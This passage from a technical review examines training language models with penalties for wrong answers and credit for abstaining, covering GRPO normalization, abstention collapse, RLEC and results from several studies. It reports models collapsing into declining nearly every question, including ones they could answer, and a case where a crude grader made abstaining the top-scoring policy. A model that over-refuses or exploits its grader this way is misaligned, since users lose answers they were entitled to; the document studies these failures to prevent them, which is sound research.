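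Some training with harsh penalties has avoided collapse without a new objective of this kind. He et al. trained one Qwen3-4B model on accuracy targets from 0 to 0.9, stated in the prompt, without dividing advantages by the standard deviation. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. A target of 0.9 corresponds to a penalty of 9, at which Bottman and Oblomkov's models abstained on almost every question.

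The mixture of targets may explain the difference. He and colleagues set the target to 0 in a tenth of cases and otherwise drew it evenly from 0 to 0.9, so the average penalty at the start was about 1.4. A model that ignored the target and answered everything would break even with an average q of 0.58. They then gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which lowered the break-even q to about 0.41 by the end. Averaged over all targets, answering may well have increased reward for much of the run, even though it did not at the highest targets.

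Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate models on logic puzzles at different penalties and obtained a range of useful trade-offs between answering and avoiding errors. But according to Bottman and Oblomkov, in the same experiments abstentions rose temporarily at one penalty, and at a harsher one the model collapsed into abstaining on every puzzle. The results suggest that the penalty's size relative to the model's accuracy matters more than whether there is a penalty.

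### What a training team should log

A falling answer rate can mean justified abstention, collapse or lost ability, and the average reward does not distinguish them. A team can tell them apart using a fixed set of questions that the base model answers correctly with a probability q clearly above t*. It should choose these questions with one batch of samples and confirm them with another, because a single small batch will admit some unsuitable questions. At λ = 3, for example, a question right at the threshold has a 10% chance of producing eight correct answers in a row.

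The team then needs the model's coverage on this set and its accuracy when it has to answer.

| Coverage on known questions | Forced-answer accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Training has kept both the ability and the willingness to answer |
| Low | High | Collapse |
| Low | Low | Lost ability; abstaining may now be justified |
| High | Low | Lost ability that the model does not recognize |

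A team can easily force an answer if one token decides whether the model answers. If the model writes out its refusals, the team can instruct it to give its best guess, but the instruction may change how well it performs. Testing 500 questions 256 times each takes 128,000 responses per checkpoint, but a team needs that many only to certify individual questions. Eight answers per question are enough to estimate the average accuracy on the set to within about one percentage point.

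Reports of coverage should include the mean as well as the median, since the median in the 7B run was 1.0 even though the model still declined a third of the questions. It also helps to record both sampled and greedy responses, since a model may start answering again in sampled responses long before it does in greedy ones.

The share of groups in which every response is an abstention indicates how much the model can still learn from reward. This share is (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model attempts an answer and G is the number of responses in a group. With eight responses, it is 0.4% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 99.2% at p = 0.001. A high share is desirable on hard questions but alarming on questions the model knows, so the team should log the two separately. It should also count all-abstain groups separately from all-correct groups, which produce no reward signal either,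 because a combined count could lead the team to mistake success for collapse. He and colleagues found that groups with a single reward value eventually dominated their training.

Some developers already use such measurements to steer training. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes a method that tracks excess refusals during training and lowers the reward for refusing when there are too many. The first measurements have to come early for this kind of correction to work. Bottman and Oblomkov evaluated their models every 20 steps, which was often enough to follow a collapse that took 40 to 80 steps, but Che and colleagues' models had almost stopped answering by step 10.

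## How does normalizing rewards within a group change the penalty?

The updates described so far count a wrong answer λ times as heavily as a correct one. Many developers train with GRPO, which divides the advantages in each group of responses by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A larger penalty spreads the rewards further apart, so it increases both the advantages and this divisor. In many groups the two effects cancel exactly, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect the update.

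### A group of eight responses

Suppose a model responds eight times to one question and gives two wrong answers and six abstentions. With a penalty of λ = 1, the average reward is −0.25. Subtracting it leaves −0.75 for each wrong answer and +0.25 for each abstention, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives −1.73 and +0.58. With λ = 9, these differences and the standard deviation are both nine times as large, so the normalized rewards are the same.

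The table compares this group with one that contains all three outcomes.

| Group | Response | Average subtracted, λ = 1 | Average subtracted, λ = 9 | GRPO, λ = 1 | GRPO, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, 6 abstentions | Abstention | +0.25 | +2.25 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| | Wrong | −0.75 | −6.75 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 2 correct, 2 wrong, 4 abstentions | Correct | +1.00 | +3.00 | +1.41 | +0.74 |
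| | Abstention | 0 | +2.00 | 0 | +0.49 |
| | Wrong | −1.00 | −7.00 | −1.41 | −1.72 |

The cancellation happens in every group with exactly two different rewards. Let d be the gap between the two rewards and ρ the share of responses with the higher one. The average then lies ρd above the lower reward, so the higher reward exceeds the average by (1 − ρ)d and the lower one falls short of it by ρd. The standard deviation is d · √(ρ(1 − ρ)). Dividing removes d and leaves

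advantage of the higher reward = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)

advantage of the lower reward = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The penalty affects only d, so it drops out. Only the ranking of the outcomes remains. For any positive λ, correct answers rank above abstentions, and abstentions rank above wrong answers.

When a group contains all three outcomes, λ still affects the advantages. In the second group of the table, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of abstaining from 0 to 0.49 and lowers that of a correct answer from 1.41 to 0.74. As λ grows further, both advantages approach 0.58, so the update reinforces a correct answer barely more than an abstention.

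A group in which all eight responses have the same outcome provides no reward signal. He and colleagues counted the groups with one, two and three different outcomes during GRPO training with penalties. Groups with three outcomes were rare and became rarer, because they require a question that the model sometimes declines to answer, sometimes answers correctly and sometimes answers wrongly. Most of the groups that still provided a signal had two outcomes, so the size of the penalty had no effect on them.

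### A lone answer moves the threshold to one half

The cancellation matters most for a model that rarely answers. Most of its groups contain only abstentions, and most of the others contain a single answer. If that answer is correct, it has the higher reward and ρ = 1/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. If it is wrong, the abstentions have the higher reward and ρ = (G − 1)/G. The formulas give the lone answer an advantage of +√(G − 1) in the first case and −√(G − 1) in the second, or ±2.65 in a group of eight. Che and colleagues derive the average push on the logit of answering:

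p · √(G − 1) · (2q − 1)

Without the division, the push would be proportional to p · [(1 + λ)q − λ], which equals p · (2q − 1) only when λ = 1. When a model rarely answers, GRPO therefore trains it as if the penalty were 1, whatever value the developer chose, and the threshold becomes 1/2 instead of t*.

The next table applies this to λ = 4.5, where t* is 0.82, and groups of eight.

| Correctness probability q | Expected reward of answering | GRPO push, divided by p |
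|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.85 | −1.06 |
| 0.6 | −1.20 | +0.53 |
| 0.75 | −0.38 | +1.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.45 | +2.12 |

With a penalty of 4.5, answering questions with q between 0.50 and 0.82 loses reward on average, but the update still makes the model more likely to answer them. A developer who chose that penalty to prevent such answers would be training the model to give them. A penalty below 1 causes the opposite error. At λ = 0.5, answering a question with q = 0.4 earns 0.1 points on average, but GRPO makes a model that rarely answers even less likely to answer it. At λ = 1, normalization changes nothing, which Che and colleagues mention when they reconcile their theory with the success of TruthRL, a method that uses that penalty.

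The distortion arises because GRPO calculates the divisor from the same few responses that it scores. At λ = 4.5, the standard deviation of a group of eight is 1.49 with one wrong answer and 0.33 with one correct answer, so GRPO shrinks the losses much more than the gains. If it used the question's true standard deviation over all possible responses, the divisor would be the same for both groups, and the direction of the average push would still follow the break-even rule.

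When a model answers often enough for each group to contain many answers, the group's standard deviation is close to the true one, and the threshold is close to t* again. For a question between the two thresholds, the update then lowers the probability of answering when it is high and raises it when it is low. Che and colleagues show that this probability settles at a value proportional to 1/G. For q = 0.6, λ = 4.5 and groups of eight, averaging over all possible groups gives a value of about 0.21. With greedy decoding, the model would still abstain on this question, but with sampling it would answer about one time in five, losing 1.2 points on average each time. With larger groups, it would answer less often.

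This calculation treats each question separately. In a full model, updates from other questions could move the probability away from this value.

### The same bias in stated probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a similar distortion in models that cannot abstain. Their models predicted the probability of an uncertain event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model earns the highest average reward under this rule by stating the true probability.

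Their first experiment used 10,000 simulated yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With GRPO, a small model learned to state 0.01, the lowest available probability, for every category whose true probability was below one half, and 0.99, the highest, for every category above it. The calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced it to 0.002.

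Qwen3-4B was then trained to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 when rewards were divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 when they were not. Accuracy on the yes/no predictions was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

The explanation is similar to the one for the lone answer. Once most of a model's predictions are above one half, its rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen. GRPO then divides by a larger number in the groups that should correct the overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, the cap on update size that developers often use with GRPO, and found that it did not cause the bias.

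### How quickly answers disappear

Group normalization also speeds up a collapse when each group contains several answers. The 1/time decay described earlier comes from a push on the logit that is proportional to p. GRPO divides this push by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about √(p · M), where M = q + (1 − q)λ² is the average squared reward of an answer. The resulting push is proportional to √p, which is much larger than p when p is small. Because p is close to e^v at low answer rates, the loss then shrinks like 1/time².

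The faster decay lasts until the answer rate falls to about 1/G. Below that rate, most groups with a signal contain only one answer, so the push is again proportional to p.

| Method | Probability of answering | Push on the logit | Decay of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Any low value | Proportional to p | About 1/time |
| GRPO | Low, but well above 1/G | Proportional to √p | 1/time² |
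| GRPO | Well below 1/G | Proportional to p | About 1/time |
| GRPO, discarding groups without a signal | Well below 1/G | Constant | Exponential in the number of steps |

With groups of eight, the faster decay ends at an answer rate of around 12%, so its range is narrow. With groups of 256, it continues down to about 0.4%.

A harsher penalty has little effect on speed, even in the faster range. Che and colleagues calculated the push for a question with q = 0.3 and groups of 256. Raising λ from 1 to 50 made the push 87 times as strong without normalization but only about twice as strong under GRPO.

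They tested these predictions on a four-parameter component that decided whether to answer, using a fixed internal signal from a Qwen2.5 model and pre-graded answers. If the push is proportional to a power of p, the slope of a log-log plot of the push against p equals that power. The slope was 0.507 with group normalization (predicted 0.5) and 0.951 without it (predicted 1). Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which the behavior changed by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. Below that rate, the push did not depend on λ.

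These are close matches, but they come from runs that trained only a very small component. The runs in which Che and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters used leave-one-out advantages, so they show neither the faster decay nor the shift of the threshold.

### Why discarding groups without a signal does not help

One remedy for groups that contain only abstentions is to discard them. DAPO, an open-source training system that Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, discards every group whose rewards are all the same and samples more questions until the batch is full, so that every group in the batch contributes to the update.

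Suppose the model answers with probability 0.001, each batch has 256 questions, and each question gets eight responses. Only about 0.8% of groups contain an answer, so an ordinary batch of 2,048 responses has about two useful groups. To fill a batch with them, DAPO would have to sample about 257,000 responses. The average update would be about 125 times as large but would require about 125 times as many responses.

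Che and colleagues prove that this balance is exact for the average push from reward, for all values of p, q, λ and G. Filtering changes how often the model is updated per sampled response, but not the mixture of correct and wrong answers in the useful groups. If that mixture pushes the model towards abstaining, filtering delivers the same push in fewer, larger steps. The collapse is then exponential in the number of steps, but it takes as many sampled responses as under plain GRPO.

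Filtering weakens a KL anchor, because the anchor acts once per step and filtering leaves fewer steps for the same number of responses. In the example, the anchor would act about 125 times less often, although DAPO itself does not use one. For a question with q = 0.3 and groups of eight, Che and colleagues estimate that β would have to be about 0.26 to stop the fall, far above the usual values.

In practice, developers limit how many extra responses the system may sample. Once answers are rare enough, the system cannot fill a batch within that limit, and training stalls. This happened when Che and colleagues tried to compare the two methods with the signal from the real model. On most questions, the model answered or abstained so consistently that the system reached its sampling limit at the first step. The evidence that filtering does not help is therefore a proof and an exact calculation,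 without a training run to confirm them.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

Group normalization causes another problem when a developer trains one model to handle many penalties stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. The developer can do this by drawing a new confidence target t for each question and applying the matching penalty, t/(1 − t).

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, called this method Explicit Risk Thresholding. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1. On AIME 2024, the trained model abstained and made errors at nearly the same rates whatever the value of t. It abstained too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Errors became rarer during training, but the ratio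 of correct to wrong answers did not improve as t rose.

Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on so many targets at once, and instead trained models to state their confidence. Similarly, Mohamadi, Wang and Li report in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that separate models, each trained with one fixed penalty, did better than a single model trained with varying penalties. These results gave reason to suspect that one small model could not learn so many policies.

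He and colleagues, at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, found a simpler explanation in October 2026. All eight responses to a question share the same target, so the target affects only the size of the penalty within the group. When a group has only two outcomes, GRPO's division removes the difference in penalty size between targets. A wrong answer grouped with the same number of abstentions therefore gets the same advantage whether the prompt gives a target of 0.1 or 0.9. When He and colleagues repeated Explicit Risk Thresholding, the abstention rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 stayed almost identical throughout training.

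### Training without the division

RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets) still subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. This restores the effect of the confidence target. However, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at a target of 0.99, so questions with high targets can dominate the update and make training unstable.

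RLEC therefore draws targets only up to 0.9 and multiplies all rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number that the developer chooses. A correct answer earns (1 − t)^b, a wrong one loses t(1 − t)^(b − 1), and an abstention still earns 0. The expected reward of answering is

(1 − t)^(b − 1) · (q − t)

The first factor is always positive, so the break-even threshold is t for every b. GRPO's division would have cancelled this factor too.

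| Target t | Correct, b = 0 | Wrong, b = 0 | Correct, b = 1 | Wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 | −0.11 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1 | −9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

At b = 0, the rewards are unchanged. At b = 1, the rewards for correct and wrong answers differ by 1 at every target, and the target affects only where the reward for abstaining falls between them. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns from rewards that differ greatly between targets and later from smaller, more stable ones.

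He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions about supplied passages, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. They tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose, the model abstained more often and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased. Changing the target had almost no effect on models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding, a fixed penalty of 1, or a plain 1/0 reward.

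Abstention also rose fairly smoothly as the target increased, including between 0.90 and 0.95, which is beyond the range used in training. To measure this, He and colleagues varied the target in steps of 0.01 on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 and sampled 1,024 responses to each problem at every step. At low targets, the model abstained in place of many wrong answers while its share of correct answers hardly changed, so it was evidently identifying likely errors and not just abstaining at random.

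However, models that respond to a target don't always meet it. At a target of 90%, average accuracy on answered questions was only about 81%, with wide variation between benchmarks. On GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy on answered questions met every target tested. It fell short by an average of 26 percentage points on AA-Omniscience and 38 points on SimpleQA-Verified, both of which test factual knowledge. With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the shortfalls were still 21 and 37 points. The training questions may explain part of this, since they gave the models practice in judging calculations and evidence they were given, but little in judging whether they remembered a fact.

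### Which of RLEC's changes matter

Removing the division had the clearest effect. When He and colleagues restored it and left the rest of RLEC unchanged, the abstention rates at the three targets nearly overlapped again. Doubling the group size to 16 did not fix Explicit Risk Thresholding either, although it roughly doubled the compute used for sampling. On the passage questions, groups with all three outcomes soon disappeared. More remained on the mathematics problems, but the abstention rates still largely overlapped. This fits the earlier example, in which a ninefold increase in the penalty had only a muted effect even in a group with three outcomes.

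The choice of b mattered mainly during training. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, it distinguished them only after about 400 steps, and with b fixed at 1, it barely distinguished them at all. With the rising schedule, the abstention rate at the highest target separated from the rates at the other targets around the middle of training and stayed separate.

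The final results for the 4-billion-parameter model favor the schedule less clearly. In the next table, accuracy is measured with the target at 0, and the shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions fell below the target. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and an abstention scores 0. All figures pool the questions from the eight benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Shortfall | Score |
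|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1/0 reward | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| b fixed at 0 | 57.0% | 0.010 | 0.222 |
| b fixed at 0.5 | 57.2% | 0.008 | 0.222 |
| b fixed at 1 | 58.3% | 0.029 | 0.198 |
| b rising from 0 to 1 | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |

Fixed values of 0 and 0.5 gave slightly smaller shortfalls and higher scores than the schedule. He and colleagues chose the schedule because it had the highest accuracy among the versions that distinguished the targets. Its advantage was largest on AIME, where its accuracy was 19.8% against 16.3% and 15.6%, but that benchmark has only 30 problems. Each version was trained only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

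These experiments change the target in the prompt and the penalty in the reward together. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a design that separates them. One set of models trains with three thresholds stated in the prompt and a penalty that matches each one, while another trains with the same thresholds but a fixed penalty of 0.75. If both sets learned to respond to the thresholds equally well, the penalty would not need to match them. The design also compares groups of four and eight responses, using leave-one-out advantages. With these advantages, group size affects only the noise in the updates, whereas under GRPO it would also change which questions the model learns to answer.

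### The case for keeping the division

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a 1/0 reward, dividing by the standard deviation acts as a separate step size for each question. If a model solves a question with probability s, the standard deviation of its reward is √(s(1 − s)), and the update without this division is roughly proportional to s(1 − s). A question with s = 0.5 then produces an update about 13 times as large as one with s = 0.02. The division reduces that ratio to about 3.6, so the model learns more from questions that it almost always fails or almost always solves.

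Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of the expected reward is also small on such questions, so the gradient changes slowly and larger steps can be taken without overshooting. Their proof that GRPO converges faster assumes that updates on one question do not interfere with others. In their experiments, this assumption nearly held at first but became less accurate during training.

One experiment compared training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The two versions performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the version with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was within the variation between runs.

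These benefits are consistent with the evidence against the division in penalty training. With a 1/0 reward, there is no penalty to distort and the correct answer is always the best response, so rescaling a question's update changes how quickly the model learns that answer. With a three-way reward, the best response depends on how the possible gain compares with the possible loss, and the division changes that comparison.

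Removing the division may also lower accuracy only slightly. He and colleagues trained models on a plain 1/0 reward and measured accuracies over the eight benchmarks of 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without it.

Ge and colleagues also tested a compromise that divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch. At 1.5 billion parameters, it performed worse than dividing within each group. Its benefit for penalty training would be that it scales all questions in a batch equally, so a wrong answer would still count λ times as much as a correct one. Their experiments used only 1/0 rewards, so they do not show how well this would work with a penalty.

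## What happened in studies that trained models with a fixed penalty?

Most groups that train with a penalty choose one value of λ and keep it throughout. Without any penalty, the same kind of training can nearly eliminate abstention. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. They then gave the models questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a key number missing. In one test of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or less after training.

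They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% when trained without the unanswerable problems. But this reward mainly teaches a model to spot faulty questions. If a question has no answer with probability u, the expected reward is u for refusing and (1 − u)q for answering, where q is the chance of being right if an answer exists. If a problem is 90% likely to be solvable, and the model has a 15% chance of solving it if it is, guessing still has the higher expected reward, 0.135 compared with 0.1 for refusing. To train a model to decline problems that are solvable but too hard for it, abstaining has to score higher than a wrong answer.

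### The same models with and without credit for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind SimpleQA) compared a two-way reward with a three-way reward. The two-way reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-way reward, which they call TruthRL, was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so λ = 1. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question-answering benchmarks. The models could read retrieved documents in some tests and had to rely on memory in others.

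Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
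| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

The two-way reward produced the most correct answers in every row. The three-way reward produced a share of correct answers 6 to 10 percentage points lower than the two-way reward did, and a share of wrong answers 29 to 58 points lower.

In the best-known result, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG when given documents fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%. Larger models changed less. Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 26.4% to 17.3%, while its correct answers were almost unchanged at about 58%.

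Answering from memory, Qwen2.5-7B did much worse on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Before training, it answered 7.9% of these questions correctly and 76.7% wrongly. After training, it answered 3.6% correctly and 5.3% wrongly, and abstained on the other 91.1%.

Much of that abstention is correct under the rule. At λ = 1, a question is worth answering only if q is above 0.5. If a share s of the questions meets this condition, a model that answers everything gets more than s/2 of the whole set right on average. The two-way version of the same model answered 98% of MuSiQue and got 13.2% right, so s is unlikely to be much above 26%. Under the rule, the model should therefore abstain on at least roughly three quarters of the questions, and possibly on nearly all of them.

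It is unclear whether the rest of the drop was excessive. The model lost more than half of its correct answers, but some of those were probably lucky guesses on questions with a low q. Only 40% of the answers it still gave were right, so it would have scored slightly better by abstaining on everything. It may have abstained on some questions it should have answered, while still answering others it should have skipped. A forced-answer test would help to distinguish these two errors.

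### Did the abstentions fall on the right questions?

Elsewhere, abstention was better targeted at questions the model was likely to get wrong. Llama with documents abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost none of the tested methods could answer, compared with 24.0% of the whole test set. During training, abstention became more common in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups that contained an abstention and at least one correct answer. If training had encouraged abstention on all questions alike, it would have become more common in both kinds of group.

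The caution also did not spread to mathematics. On GSM8K, the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. On the same test, a model trained with a supervised method that teaches models to write "I don't know" for questions they had missed abstained on 91.3% of problems.

Rewarding or penalizing abstention changed the results only moderately. A reward of −0.5 for abstaining, which puts the threshold for answering at 0.25, led to abstentions on 15.4% of CRAG questions. A reward of +0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.75, led to abstentions on 33.7%.

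The choice of grader mattered far more. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge answers, since a correct answer can take many forms. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. A checker that misses valid answers lowers q as measured in training. If a model is right 53% of the time and the checker accepts nine in ten of its correct answers, its measured accuracy is 48%, and answering everything loses reward at λ = 1. A cruder checker could lower q below the threshold even on easy questions. Abstaining would then earn the most reward as graded, though not under the reward the developer intended.

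### Penalties from 1 to 20 on logic puzzles

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li first tested whether a warning in the prompt was enough to make models abstain. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On GSM8K, abstentions stayed close to zero at every penalty. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained, although 6% to 36% of the answers were wrong. The warning had some effect on harder, graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with no stated penalty and 21% of the time with a 100-point penalty. At that penalty, it should have answered only when it was at least 99% sure. In one mathematics example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and drafted "I don't know" as the safest response, but then gave a wrong number.

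These models are from 2025 or earlier. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to stated penalties, but too weakly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li concluded that the penalty has to be part of training, and they call their method for doing this Reinforced Hesitation.

One study trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each run lasted 312 steps and used no KL anchor. The study used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty kept its full weight. The penalized runs differed only in the penalty size, λ, and a formatting penalty tied to it.

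Without a penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 16% wrong. Trained with a penalty of λ = 1, it got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. At λ = 5, it got 65.9% right and about 0.6% wrong, as its scores under different test penalties imply. Models trained with moderate penalties abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they could tell the two kinds apart.

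The run at λ = 10 nearly collapsed and then recovered. Around step 80, the model abstained on up to 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to about 10%, while abstentions on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. If the run had ended at step 100, it might well have been reported as a collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention runs lasted 100 steps, so their two models at λ = 9.4 might also have recovered with more training.

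At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. The other runs suggest that this was a real collapse, because the same base model learned a far better policy when trained at λ = 5. That policy scores 0.547 points per puzzle even with a 20-point penalty for each error, while total abstention scores 0. However, a caption in the appendix gives correct rates of 40% to 70% across the penalties, which does not fit total abstention at λ = 20.

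### When does a small change in reward silence a model?

Jha and colleagues kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward r for abstaining, so the threshold was (r + 1)/2. Besides Granite-3.3-2B, they trained Qwen3-4B on the medical multiple-choice questions of MedMCQA. Each base model's accuracy without an option to abstain, which estimates the average correctness probability q̄, was 46.8% for Granite and 67.5% for Qwen. Answering everything beats abstaining on everything when q̄ is above the threshold, so the fourth column of the table should predict which runs are at risk.

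| Model | Reward for abstaining | Threshold | q̄ minus threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.22 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 0.375 | +0.09 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite | 0 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.43 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | 0.375 | +0.30 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
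| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0.5 | +0.18 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 0.65 | +0.03 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The model abstained on most questions only in the two runs with a negative margin. Jha and colleagues attribute Qwen's steadier behavior to its size and better calibration. But its higher accuracy alone may explain the difference, because that accuracy was further above the threshold at the same reward.

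Granite abstained on every question when trained at r = 0.3, but it lost very few points by doing so under that scoring rule. Abstaining on 100 questions earns 30 points, and the Granite model trained at r = 0 would have earned about 32, which is no real difference on a test of about 100 questions. A reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" gives a model with 47% accuracy little reason to answer.

The supervised warm-ups shifted the value of r above which the models abstained on most questions, apparently because they lowered accuracy. After the warm-up with random abstentions, Granite was right on about 40% of the MedMCQA questions it attempted at r = −0.5. At that accuracy, answering should break even with abstaining at r = −0.2, and abstentions rose from 21% at r = −0.25 to 73% at r = 0. On MATH, the models that had learned to abstain on missed questions got 26% to 35% of their attempts right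 at the lowest values of r, which puts the break-even value between about −0.5 and −0.3. Their abstentions rose from 44% at r = −0.5 to 81% at r = −0.25.

At r = 0, that MATH model abstained on 96.1% of problems and scored about zero, much worse than the +32 per hundred problems that the model trained without a warm-up would have scored.

One series, which used the same kind of warm-up on MedMCQA, does not fit the pattern because abstentions stayed between 4% and 8% at every reward tested. At r = 0.1, the model answered 95% of the questions and got slightly less than half of them right, even though it would have earned more by abstaining on everything.

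### Coverage before and after training

The next table lists runs in which abstaining earned 0. The "correct" columns cover all questions, while the last column gives the trained model's accuracy on the questions it answered. A dash means the study reports no figure or none applies.

| Model | Questions | λ | Coverage before | Coverage after | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy on answers |
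|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, with documents | 1 | 92% | 76% | 48.8% | 56.6% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, from memory | 1 | 85% | 55% | 40.1% | 38.7% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG, from memory | 1 | 79% | 34% | 30.6% | 24.9% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MuSiQue, from memory | 1 | 85% | 9% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Logic puzzles | 1 | near 100% | 81% | – | 77.5% | 96% |
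| Qwen3-1.7B | Logic puzzles | 5 | near 100% | 67% | – | 65.9% | 99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Logic puzzles | 10 | near 100% | about 60% | – | about 60% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Logic puzzles | 20 | near 100% | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Granite-3.3-2B | MedMCQA | 1 | 93% | 21% | 44.8% | 15.0% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | MedMCQA | 1 | 93% | 83% | 65.4% | 55.7% | 67% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | MATH, after warm-up on missed questions | 1 | 100% | 4% | 46.0% | 1.9% | 49% |

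Accuracy on answered questions rose in most runs where both figures are known, but fell slightly for Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, from 71% to 67%. The drop could be chance, since there were so few test questions, but there is no evidence from this run that the extra abstentions were on the harder questions.

### Why didn't more of these runs collapse?

Che and colleagues give three reasons why TruthRL's success is compatible with their theory: the penalty was 1, the training questions were easy enough or came with documents, and training was short, so a rising reward could have hidden a collapse. They apply the same reasons to *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reran TruthRL's reward as a baseline for its own method. Each reason can be partly checked against the published figures.

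A penalty of 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning a useful policy. The logic-puzzle model learned useful policies at penalties of 5 and 10, while Granite almost stopped answering at a penalty of 1, as did the TruthRL model with the rule-based checker. A penalty of 1 does remove the distortion that GRPO's division causes, and it keeps the threshold for answering at a moderate 0.5.

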